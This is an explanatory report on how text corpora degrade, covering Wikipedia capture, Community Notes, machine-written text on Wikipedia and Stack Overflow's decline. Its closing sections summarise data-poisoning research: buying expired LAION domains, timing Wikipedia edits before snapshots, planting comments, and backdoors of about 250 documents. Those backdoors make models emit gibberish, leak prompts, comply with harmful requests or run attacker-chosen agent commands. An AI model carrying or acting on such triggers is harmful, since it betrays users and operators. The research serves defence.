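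Both mechanisms fail under these conditions. Blocking dissenters removes the contributors most likely to be right about the disputed articles, and the fake accounts add votes that are not independent. Because most of the remaining voters were on the wrong side, Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger group would have been more likely to reach the wrong answer. Correction also stops, because an administrator can reverse any edit and block whoever made it. In the balance, *w* becomes as long as the group's time in power.

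Croatian Wikipedia needed outside help, which came slowly. Editors raised concerns on Wikimedia's central discussion site in 2013, but Kubura was not globally banned until November 2020. The 2021 assessment attributes this to a broader weakness. According to a passage reproduced in The Signpost (2021), the central process for such complaints had evidently failed and there was no adequate alternative. Any snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia from those years would contain the group's version of events.

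It is harder to say how common such capture is. Researchers have treated Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in size and age, as an edition that resisted it. But on March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six of its administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) notes that the Foundation gave no public explanation. Magazines had accused the edition of nationalist bias, but an experienced editor there told The Signpost anonymously that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to be working together. Without the Foundation's reasons, the bans are weak evidence of a second capture. They do show how much the edition, with over 704,000 articles and only 10 active administrators, depends on a few people.

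### Requiring opponents to agree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has a voting rule that limits the power of organised groups. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This "bridging" rule replaced a majority rule in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

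X does not ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, with a formula that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and a note generally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.4 to appear.

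A simplified case shows why a large faction can't win by numbers. Let *μ* be 0.3, let all raters be equally generous, and let them fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 90 members of the first camp call a note helpful, and all 10 members of the second call it unhelpful. To match both sets of ratings, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must equal 0.7 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ must equal −0.3. The solution is *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 80% of each camp calls another note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, *i*ₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. Adding another thousand like-minded people to the first camp would not change either result. (The real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero and applies other checks.)

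There is some evidence that the system works. Bertani and colleagues report lower polarization after the rule change. Selvam and colleagues cite studies in which notes reduced the spread of misinformation and raised trust in fact-checking, though four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which community fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals, but describes only weak consensus that notes reduce engagement with false posts, especially soon after posting.

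The rule also leaves most notes unpublished. By January 2025, users had written 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% had reached "helpful" status, although almost 60% of individual ratings were "helpful", and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Many of the unpublished notes may be bad, but Truong and colleagues cite one study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never had those notes shown. Published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, and by then most people who would see a post had probably seen it.

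To find out how many good notes the rule itself blocks, Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the system held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were much sparser, as they are in practice, it held back more than 40% in every condition they tried, even with all raters still honest. Too few ratings per note therefore seem to be a bigger problem than the rule.

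Dishonest raters made the simulation results much worse. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, no helpful notes got through. X filters out raters who often disagree with the consensus, but by then the dishonest raters had shifted the consensus itself. The simulated raters never changed tactics or responded to each other as real people would, so 12% is not a forecast for X. Selvam and colleagues also found that coordinated accounts can sometimes fake agreement between opposing camps, and they say X has since added defences.

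Wikipedia would lose much of its coverage if it hid every sentence until opponents had approved it. The rule also would not have saved Croatian Wikipedia, because it needs opponents who can vote, and the administrators there were blocking them. For the rule to work, someone other than the administrators would have had to control the accounts.

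## Quality drift: how a corpus worsens without an attacker

A group of editors on Croatian Wikipedia set out to control what the articles said, but a collection can also get worse when everyone who writes for it means well. Quality drift is a gradual, unintended decline in a collection's quality. Researchers can look for it by measuring one property of the collection, such as its accuracy, verifiability or coverage, at two dates. A single measurement, even a poor one, can't show drift because the collection may always have been that bad.

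Drift is unintentional, unlike data poisoning, and it happens in the collection of text, whereas model collapse happens in a model. It would be a problem for human readers even if nobody trained a model on the text.

### A newcomer with a chatbot

Suppose a new Wikipedia editor asks a chatbot for a paragraph about the river in her town. The paragraph reads well and has four references, so she pastes it into an article. All four sources exist, but two don't support the claims they're cited for. She isn't trying to mislead anyone or influence an AI system, so this isn't poisoning. It also isn't model collapse, because no one has trained a model on the paragraph.

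Bad paragraphs contribute to drift if they arrive faster than before, or stay up longer, so that the share of unsupported claims on the site rises. A single bad paragraph isn't drift, since people have always added them and editors have always removed some.

Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and other new editors to Wikipedia, expects cases like this to be common. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, it says that long-standing editors are unlikely to paste in chatbot text without checking the sources, but that many casual or new editors may unknowingly add bad content.

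Other contributors' motives are often harder to judge than the newcomer's. The Signpost (2024) describes a user who created three articles in one day, all of which a detector identified as machine-written. The same user changed the outcome in an article on the "War in Dibra" from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and removed key text. An hour later the user created a page called "Uprising in Dibra", which moderators have since deleted. This looks like deliberate slanting with a chatbot's help, so it doesn't count as drift. It probably isn't data poisoning either, since nothing suggests that the user was thinking of AI systems rather than human readers. Counts of machine-written text include both this user's articles and the newcomer's paragraph, because a detector would flag them all.

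### How much machine-written text enters Wikipedia

The Signpost was reviewing one of the first attempts to measure how common such text is. In 2024, researchers ran two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on recently created Wikipedia articles. Detectors give each text a score, and the researchers chose the cutoff for machine-written text so that the detectors flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At that cutoff, the detectors flagged just over 5% of new English articles.

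The share of flagged articles is not the same as the share of machine-written ones, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written articles, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written articles that it flags by mistake. Then:

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the detector flags 5% of articles and its false-alarm rate on human writing is 1%, then about 4% of articles are machine-written if it catches all of them, and about 7% if it catches only 60%. The 2024 result therefore implies a machine-written share of at least roughly 4%, provided that human writing did not change in a way that triggers more false alarms.

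Newer figures are several times higher. They come from Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have looked for machine-written text on Wikipedia since 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, she told IEEE Spectrum that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on the English edition in late 2025, and 15% or 16% in early 2026, in an interview published in October 2026. Lebleu has worked with the company that makes Pangram.

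Lebleu called the figures a "very conservative lower bound" because Pangram produced no false positives on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT. If the false positive rate *f* is close to zero, nearly every flag is correct, and the only remaining error is missed machine-written text, which makes the estimate too low.

Independent tests support her claim about false alarms. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, and it flagged one as machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran version 4 of the detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two.

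Pangram misses machine-written text far more often than it wrongly flags human text. When models rewrote human abstracts, it classified between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the results as entirely human. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites with a reputation for machine-written content, assuming all 105 were machine-written. If it also misses 31% on Wikipedia, the true share for late 2025 was about 29% (0.20 ÷ 0.69). This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether Wikipedia drafts are as hard to classify as those articles.

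The figures include drafts, which reviewers can reject before they become articles, so the share that reaches readers is probably lower. Lebleu also said most of the flagged submissions come from new editors.

She gave two possible reasons for the decline in early 2026. People may have submitted less machine-written text because of Wikipedia's new rules against it, which newcomers now see in welcome messages and editing advice. Or newer models may write text that Pangram is less likely to detect. If the true share had stayed at 29%, Pangram's detection rate would have had to drop from 69% to about 53% to explain the whole decline.

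A drop of that size is possible. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram's miss rate on rewritten abstracts depended strongly on which version of a model had written them. Longterm Wiki's *Wikipedia and AI Content* also mentions a "Humanizer" plugin from January 2026 that used Wikipedia's guide to spotting AI text to help such text pass as human. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to test Pangram on encyclopedia articles written by the models people were using in each period.

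Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026) describes AIlog, a volunteer's tool that flags edits whose summaries seem machine-written, on the theory that the edits probably are too. Its developer said that a new editor attempts such an edit on the English Wikipedia about every half hour, or about 48 times a day. About 55% of the tool's flags are false alarms, so if the half-hour figure counts every flag, the actual number is closer to 22 a day.

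These figures describe what people are adding now. The encyclopedia as a whole has changed much less, because most of its text predates chatbots. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, 2026) estimates the effect of language models on articles at about 1% in certain categories. For comparison, the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English web pages in a sample from July 2026.

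Human editors can also introduce machine-written claims indirectly, by citing websites that publish them. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that over 30,000 Wikipedia references link to French-language news sites that journalists had identified as heavily machine-generated.

### How often the text is wrong

Machine-written text lowers a collection's quality only if it is worse than what people would have written. The best evidence about Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In early 2025, its staff began seeing more student work with typical chatbot features, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix this formatting, so the staff wanted to know whether the content was accurate.

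Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran every new article that its participants had written since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles (5.8%), all written after ChatGPT's release. Staff then checked the flagged articles against their sources. About 7% cited sources that did not exist, and more than two-thirds failed verification.

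An invented source is easy to catch, because the link leads nowhere or a search for the title finds nothing. Failed verification, where a real source doesn't support the text, is harder to catch because someone has to find the source and read it. Lebleu says invented references have become much rarer now that chatbots can search the web, but citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. A machine-written passage in it cited German and French sources that were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different organism.

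Wiki Education did no matching audit of the articles that Pangram had not flagged, so its audit can't show how much worse the flagged articles are than ordinary Wikipedia articles. In the Hacker News discussion of *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, one reader objected that failed verification has always been rampant on the site and asked for the rate in a control group.

The missing comparison matters because human-written articles also do badly on this test. Walden, Ricci and colleagues found that 26.5% of the cited claims in the biographies they examined had no support on the cited page. If an article has ten such claims and each fails independently at that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one fails. An auditor who failed every article with even one unsupported claim would fail nearly all ordinary biographies too, and two-thirds would look like a good result.

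Wiki Education's staff found that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, compared with roughly one claim in four in the biographies. This difference is the strongest sign that the flagged articles really were worse.

The staff also knew that Pangram had flagged the articles, which may have made them stricter. In a blind audit, they would have checked flagged and unflagged articles without knowing which were which. Pangram would also be less likely to flag a chatbot draft that a student had rewritten with the sources open, so the audit may mostly describe careless use. The students wrote for a course, with training and a deadline, so their habits may differ from those of other newcomers.

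In the first half of 2026, Wiki Education kept running participants' edits through Pangram and automatically emailed people whose text it flagged. Wiki Education does not treat a flag as proof of AI use, but still finds that flagged text is very likely to fail verification (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). Pangram sometimes flags existing Wikipedia passages that students have copied into their drafts, probably because an earlier editor had used a chatbot (Wiki Education, *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?*).

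Machine-written text would change a large encyclopedia slowly. Suppose, in round numbers, that 30% of cited claims fail verification in human-written text and 70% fail in machine-written text. Suppose also that this year's new text makes up 3% of the encyclopedia and that a fifth of it is machine-written. Then 38% of the claims in the new text fail (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%), but the rate for the whole encyclopedia rises only from 30% to 30.24%.

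A random sample of articles would barely show that change, and a model trained on the whole encyclopedia would learn mostly from older text. But someone who asks about a recent event or a newly covered subject would depend on text with the 38% rate. In a large edition, drift therefore appears first in the newest material, which is also the material people most need retrieval to find.

### Small language editions

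A small edition has much less old text to dilute the new. If half of an edition were machine-written, the failure rate in the same example would be 50%. Small editions also have few people who can spot a problem, and contributors who don't speak the language can now produce pages in it with a translation tool.

Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest case. Most of its articles came from people who did not speak Greenlandic, many of whom used machine translation that produced garbled text. In 2025 its main administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked to close the edition, and the Wikimedia committee in charge of language editions agreed. The contributors need not have meant any harm, because people who wanted the edition to grow could not tell that their additions made no sense.

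In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) examined how 889 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages were created. Bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool had largely produced 44 of the 106 Swahili articles, or 41.5%. The rate was 15% for Hindi, 13% for Vietnamese and 7% or less for most European editions.

The Swahili figure counts articles that Chen flagged as automated, whether or not they contain errors. He was comparing how different editions describe the same concepts, and he wanted to know whether automated articles distorted the comparison. He flagged an article if its creator had used the translation tool, if the creator's username ended in "bot", or if more than half of the editors in its last 30 revisions had such names. A translated article would therefore count even if a Swahili speaker had corrected every sentence. So would an article that one person wrote by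 hand if a few bots later repaired its links. The method also misses text that people translated elsewhere and pasted in.

The 106 articles also aren't a random sample of the edition, because Chen chose the concepts they cover, such as democracy, pilgrimage and chemical elements. He measured only once, so the figure can't show that Swahili Wikipedia is getting worse. Bots were writing Wikipedia articles long before ChatGPT.

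Detectors can't yet fill this gap, because they work less well outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the machine-written texts in a non-English test set, and a free detector caught only 36.3%. Using a language model to check text also costs more outside English. A speaker at the event described in Diff said that a sentence costs two to three times as much to process in Hindi as in English, because companies charge by the token and their models split Hindi into more tokens.

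Paying translators does not prevent errors. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some of these translations added errors. OKA had recommended xAI's Grok, but changed its advice after it found in its own study that ChatGPT and Claude were more accurate. Wikipedia's editors decided to let the project continue and to block any OKA translator who receives four valid warnings in six months for content that fails verification.

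### How Korean editors used a model

Korean Wikipedia shows that a community can use a language model well if experienced people control it. The edition has roughly a tenth as many articles as the English one but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, according to one of its editors. In 2025 a long-standing contributor, supported by the Wikimedia Korea association, built WikiVault, which uses a language model mainly to translate English articles into Korean. It also converts links, citations and formatting to fit the Korean site, a tedious job that ordinary translation tools do badly.

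The developers expected that easy translation could flood the site, so they added safeguards. Editors have to switch on WikiVault in their settings. They see a notice that they must review the translation, and the software tags all edits made with the tool so that others can find them.

Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, followed the results for almost ten months. Only 55 editors used WikiVault, and nearly 80% had made more than 1,000 edits before first using it. They created 7,607 articles, an average of 138 per editor. These made up 11.1% of all new articles in that period, and the editors' WikiVault edits accounted for 27% of all text added.

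bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht* reports that a single user of the German Wikipedia created 377 articles with ChatGPT within a few months. The German Wikipedia community had voted to ban such text, and in June 2026 an administrator deleted over 150 machine-written articles, many of them by this user, in little more than an hour. Volunteers have since rewritten some of them. In both countries a few people produced a large amount of text, but the Korean editors worked from existing articles with a tool that their community could monitor.

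Editors on the Korean site published translations faster than they reviewed them. Some compared each translation with the original before publishing it, but one told Song and colleagues about usually publishing straight away and planning to review the text later. At one point, the category for unreviewed translations held 3,366 articles. Editors set up a separate list for WikiVault articles and a team to work through them, and when the backlog persisted, they introduced a daily limit for each user in February 2026. Such a limit can stop a backlog from growing without requiring more volunteers.

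Song and colleagues also compared WikiVault articles with similar ones that editors created without it in the same week. In the week of their creation, the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed. A week later, the difference was 2 points. Editors may have been quickly removing the machine's mistakes, or the translations may have had more to trim because they were much longer.

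The study did not check whether the articles were accurate. Its evidence comes from editing records and interviews with ten users of the tool, who had reason to like it. This evidence shows that the community increased its output, noticed the downside and adjusted, but it does not show that a typical WikiVault article is as reliable as one written by hand.

One editor said that using the translation tool means assuming the English article's sources are sound, partly because some of them are hard to obtain in Korea. If a citation fails verification in English, even a perfect translation carries the problem into Korean. A reader who compares the two editions might then take their agreement as confirmation, although both rely on the same source. Some editors also worried that the Korean edition was becoming a copy of the English one, so the community held an event to write about Korean subjects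 from Korean sources.

At most 1.4% of the edits made with WikiVault came from its other feature, which drafts new articles from a web search. Editors who tried this feature found that it often relied on blogs and other sources that Wikipedia doesn't accept. One ended up searching for sources from scratch. The model was most useful when people had already selected and checked the material.

### Losing the people who write and correct

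A collection can also get worse without anyone adding bad text, if the people who keep it up to date stop contributing. Stack Overflow is the main example. When a new version of a programming language comes out, the answers about the old version stay online, and the site stays useful only if people ask and answer questions about the new one.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The estimate compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. If programmers everywhere had had fewer questions, the Russian and Chinese sites would have declined too. Activity fell among experienced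 users as well as beginners, so the loss was not limited to easy questions.

The decline has gone much further since then. By the end of 2025, people were asking only a few thousand questions a month, down from roughly 200,000 at the peak in 2014.

ChatGPT can't account for the whole decline, because the number of questions had been falling for years before its release. Many common questions already had answers, and the site closes duplicates. Newcomers had long complained of hostile treatment, and some programmers had moved to private chat groups. These causes explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. The comparison with other sites makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the early drop, but that comparison covers only the first six months. It is less certain how much of the later decline is due to chatbots, especially since a site with few questions gives experts less reason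 to visit.

The effect on quality depends on what people stop posting. The site loses little if the missing posts would mostly have been duplicates, but it loses coverage if people take new and difficult problems to a chatbot, because the solutions stay in private conversations. Song and colleagues note the concern that chatbots may thereby erode the public collections their developers depend on for training data.

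For Wikipedia, the evidence of decline is weaker and concerns readers more than editors. Longterm Wiki reports an 8% drop in human page views in 2025. Such figures depend on separating people from automated visitors, which has become harder as AI companies copy more of the web. One likely cause, mentioned in Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, is that people who get an answer from an AI-powered search are less likely to click through to the source.

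Earlier research, described in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025), compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia and detected no decrease in total views after ChatGPT's release. However, views grew more slowly in the six languages where people could use ChatGPT than in the others.

Fewer readers could mean slower corrections, though probably not by much, since the link between a hoax's page views and its survival was weak. A greater risk is that every editor starts out as a reader. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, warns that the encyclopedia is failing to grow while the rest of the internet booms. (He wrote the essay with help from a language model.)

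Chatbots seem to have had little effect on editing so far, and in at least one case machine-written text increased it. In March 2026, The Signpost reprinted the summary of a study on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Using data on 1.4 million pages, the researchers compared Wikipedia biographies that have a Grokipedia counterpart with similar ones that don't. Those with a counterpart received more human edits and more views, perhaps because the new entries drew attention to their subjects. More edits don't necessarily mean better articles, but one would expect fewer edits if machine-written articles simply replaced human ones.

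Paying people to write or label text may not avoid these problems, because paid workers use chatbots too. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. By recording keystrokes and running a detector on the summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small, and the rate may be lower for other work because chatbots summarize especially well. But unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, people paid by the task have a financial reason to use a chatbot, because they earn more if they finish faster.

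## Poisoning the data a model is trained on

Data poisoning means deliberately adding content to a collection to change what an AI system does. Quality drift is not deliberate, and although vandalism and propaganda usually are, people write them for human readers.

Someone who finds a false statement in a pretraining corpus usually can't tell from the text whether it is a mistake, propaganda or poisoning. The group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia was presumably writing for Croatian readers, but a training snapshot from those years would have contained the same claims if the group had been targeting AI systems. Researchers therefore study poisoning mostly by planting known content in their own copy of a corpus, training a model on it and seeing what changes.

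### What an attacker might want

Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse at everything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of label flipping, in which an attacker swaps the correct labels on training examples for wrong ones. A developer would probably notice the damage, because the model would do badly on ordinary tests.

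A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until it encounters a chosen trigger phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant three backdoors. One was meant to make the model answer with gibberish, another to make it repeat its prompt (which may contain a company's confidential instructions), and the third to make it comply with harmful requests. A publisher could use the gibberish backdoor to stop AI systems from summarizing its pages by putting the trigger on them.

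Attackers can also try to shift a model's preferences or beliefs. Such an attack needs no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one product over a rival, or believe that California is larger than Texas. A company would have an obvious reason to want models to favour its product.

### Two gaps in how datasets are put together

An attacker first has to get content into the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two weaknesses in how people assemble it.

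Some datasets list the web addresses of their contents instead of storing them. LAION-400M, for instance, lists addresses and captions for about 400 million images, which users have to download from the original sites. An image can change after the list is published. Domain names also expire, and a new owner can put anything at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset.

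To find out whether people still downloaded from these lists, the team bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, returning only an error message. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they swapped 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the target image 60% of the time.

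The other weakness is that Wikipedia's snapshots are copied on a predictable schedule. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random moment will probably miss the next snapshot, but a well-timed edit can be copied before anyone reverts it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit histories, rather than making edits themselves, to estimate that 6.5% of such well-timed edits would make it into the English edition's snapshot. Their estimates for other languages range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often more exposed, partly because the software copies them faster and its timing is easier to predict.

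The 6.5% is better understood as the average success rate of one well-timed edit. Later papers describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could modify, but reaching that share would require editing every article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that blocks and edit limits would probably prevent this. The risk for a single article may be higher than 6.5%, because the attacker can try again.

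Wikipedia's share of the corpus also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo corpus and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens in the Dolma 3 mixture, so the same calculation gives about 0.0026%, a hundredth as much.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about both weaknesses. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, then added hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. If an image has changed, its hash no longer matches and the downloader can discard it. This also discards images that someone has merely resized. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper's first version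 had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot weakness, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

### From a comment to a training corpus

Posting a comment takes neither an expired domain nor good timing. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a pretraining corpus by multiplying the shares that get through each stage:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

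The first number is the share of pages with comments, which the team found by scanning 181,857 Common Crawl pages. The other two are the survival rates for text extraction and filtering given earlier. The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but its stage-by-stage numbers give 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach 0.13%. That figure is the chance of success for a page picked at random from the crawl, including the 96.6% of pages with no comments to imitate. For a page with comments, the chance is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055).

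Even 4% may be too high, because only about 23% of the pages with comments accept posts without an account, and a moderator or spam filter may remove a comment before a crawler returns to the page. The team posted only on its own test sites, so it could not measure these losses. But the filtering rate comes from one pipeline, and another developer's filters might let more through.

Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Advertisements did not work as a route either. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, because the content normally loads only when someone opens the page in a browser.

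### A fixed percentage or a fixed number

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the corpus. If that is right, a larger corpus is harder to poison. An attack that needs 0.1% of the corpus would require 100 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, but 5.9 billion in the Dolma 3 mixture, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to it. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus is no harder to poison. It may even be easier to poison, because it draws on more sites where someone could place those documents.

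Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

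The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team measured success by comparing how unpredictable the models' output was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 in perplexity, the usual measure of unpredictability, means noticeably garbled text, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents showed an increase of more than 200.

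Bigger models are trained on more text, so the experiment might not have separated the effects of model size and corpus size. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an assistant model with 8 billion parameters, to include a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

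Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. A rare trigger phrase probably helps too, because it appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so the clean text does not teach the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a well-known product, by contrast, competes with everything else written about it.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for every model or attack. The Dolma 3 mixture is about 23 times larger than the largest corpus in the experiment. When the team kept training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is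 much simpler than a behavior such as stealing data, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic version of the training that turns a model into an assistant. Most people use a model only after that training.

### What survives training as an assistant

Zhang and colleagues did test this. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models as assistants on clean data. Part of the clean data came from OpenAssistant, so in this test volunteers' dialogues were part of the defense against poisoning.

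Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. Some models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and behaved normally without it. The models also leaked their prompts and favoured the planted products and false facts. In the fourth attack, the trigger did not make the models consistently more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it often made their answers incoherent. In further tests of the gibberish attack alone, the backdoor persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The models were trained on only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, which may have made them less able to learn complicated behaviour.

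Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded much more. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two answers that were identical except that the names were swapped. In clean models, the answer with the favoured name had the higher probability about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

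| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect before tuning grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the models got bigger. The larger models were also trained on more text. At about 40 tokens per parameter, that rate comes to roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The increase therefore fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its percentage, although model size may also have contributed.

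After tuning, the effect in the largest model was only 2.3 points. With 20 test questions for each pair of names, that is one or two answers out of 60, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Most of these planted claims looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the team removed the conversational labels to make the text look more natural, the largest model showed no lasting preference even at 0.1%.

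It isn't clear why planted beliefs persisted in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but mostly faded in Graf and colleagues'. The teams used different model sizes, tuning data and sets of claims. Some kinds of tuning may be better at removing a preference, but neither team designed its experiment to test that.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found that a more dangerous backdoor can also survive later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then used clean data to turn the resulting models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

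The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. The largest model's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare phrase that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. These rates would be lower if each agent had only one attempt at each request.

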